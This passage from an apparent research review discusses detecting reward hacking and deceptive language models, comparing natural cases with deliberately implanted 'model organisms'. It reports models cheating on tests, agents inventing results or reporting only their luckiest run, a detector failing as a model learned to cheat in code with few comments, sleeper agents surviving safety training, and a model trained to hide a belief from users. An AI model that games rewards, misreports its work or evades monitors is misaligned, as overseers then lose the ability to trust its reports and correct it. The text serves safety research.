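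*HackTrace* also used the detectors during reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, 82 to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. A strong penalty for detected cheating reduced the share to between 1 and 5%, and the detector stayed accurate as the model changed. A detector based on word frequencies failed under the same pressure. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the model learned to cheat in code with few comments. However, the training prompt permitted cheating throughout, so the experiment tested hacking that training had strengthened rather than hacking that arose unprompted.

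In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied hacking that emerged without such a prompt. They found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training.

Prompted hacking may also be described more openly than learned hacking. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used an automatic procedure to rewrite prompts to raise a model's reward, and compared the results with models trained by reinforcement learning. The prompts that caused frequent hacking usually explained the hack in detail. The trained models mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning, and generally only in passing. A prompt and a model's reasoning are different kinds of text, so this doesn't show that the cheating itself looked different. But it suggests that a monitor that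 reads explanations could seem more effective on prompted hacking than on learned hacking.

A larger collection of examples doesn't yet show how much the origin of hacking matters. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets and recorded whether the hacking in each example was deliberately elicited. They then tested how well language models could detect hacking in transcripts. The four strongest models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of agents using tools over many turns than on the rest. Those two datasets also differed in length, task and type of hacking, so the drop can't be attributed to whether the hacking was deliberately elicited.

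### The case for model organisms

Natural examples are often too rare to work with. At the 0.9% rate in the *HackTrace* experiment, collecting 1,000 shortcuts would take about 111,000 attempts, but it took only about 5,000 with prompts that permitted cheating. Training doesn't always solve this scarcity. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack through reinforcement learning unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks.

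Natural examples may cover only a few types of misbehaviour. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected cases of cheating by AI agents that carry out machine-learning research. When told not to cheat, the agents rarely did, and mostly in a few ways, such as inventing results or reporting only the luckiest run. The final benchmark has 41 natural cases and 128 that the researchers implanted. Using only the natural ones would have left many kinds of cheating untested.

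An even greater advantage of implanting a behaviour is that researchers know what they put in and can look for what a tool missed. In natural transcripts, a missed case may look just like an honest one. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, was already using monitors to look for cheating in its tests but had no reliable labels for checking whether the monitors worked, so it built a set of manually reviewed transcripts.

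Known labels record what researchers trained a model to do, not what it believes. Smith and colleagues note that training a lying model to hide its belief more firmly makes it more realistic, but also leaves less evidence that it has the belief. They suggest using beliefs that affect the model's other behaviour. For example, a model might learn that a user is a woman and adapt its advice accordingly, but refuse to reveal what it has assumed.

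Deliberately trained models also allow repeatable experiments. Researchers can train the same model again with one thing changed, which is how the *Lottery* study could separate the effect of the training method from that of the data order. Outsiders can't do this with a company's finished chatbot, and a suspicious answer from one usually has several possible explanations.

The strongest reason to use deliberately trained models is early warning. Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that current models don't deceive strategically in natural settings at all. If so, a developer who waited for natural examples would have no way to prepare for the first one. A single deliberately trained model can also disprove a general claim. The sleeper agents showed that ordinary safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, and that conclusion holds even if no natural model ever acquires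 one in the same way.

A tool's failure on a deliberately trained model can be more informative than its success. If the tool can't find a planted behaviour that leaves a strong trace, it will probably struggle with a natural one that leaves a weaker trace. This assumes that the model isn't damaged in a way that blocks the tool, so the checks proposed by Wang and colleagues are useful even if "natural" has no single meaning. Success on the same model shows only that the tool can work under favourable conditions.

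To make two model organisms mislead raters in similar ways, researchers would have to match both the rate of wrong answers and the share of those answers that human raters accept, and check that the raters accept them for similar reasons. They could then implant the behaviour in one copy of a model through narrow fine-tuning and in another through altered preference data, and let a third acquire it from a reward based on raters' verdicts. If a detector developed on the first two also worked on the third, that would be much better evidence than success on any number of models trained to like Italian food.
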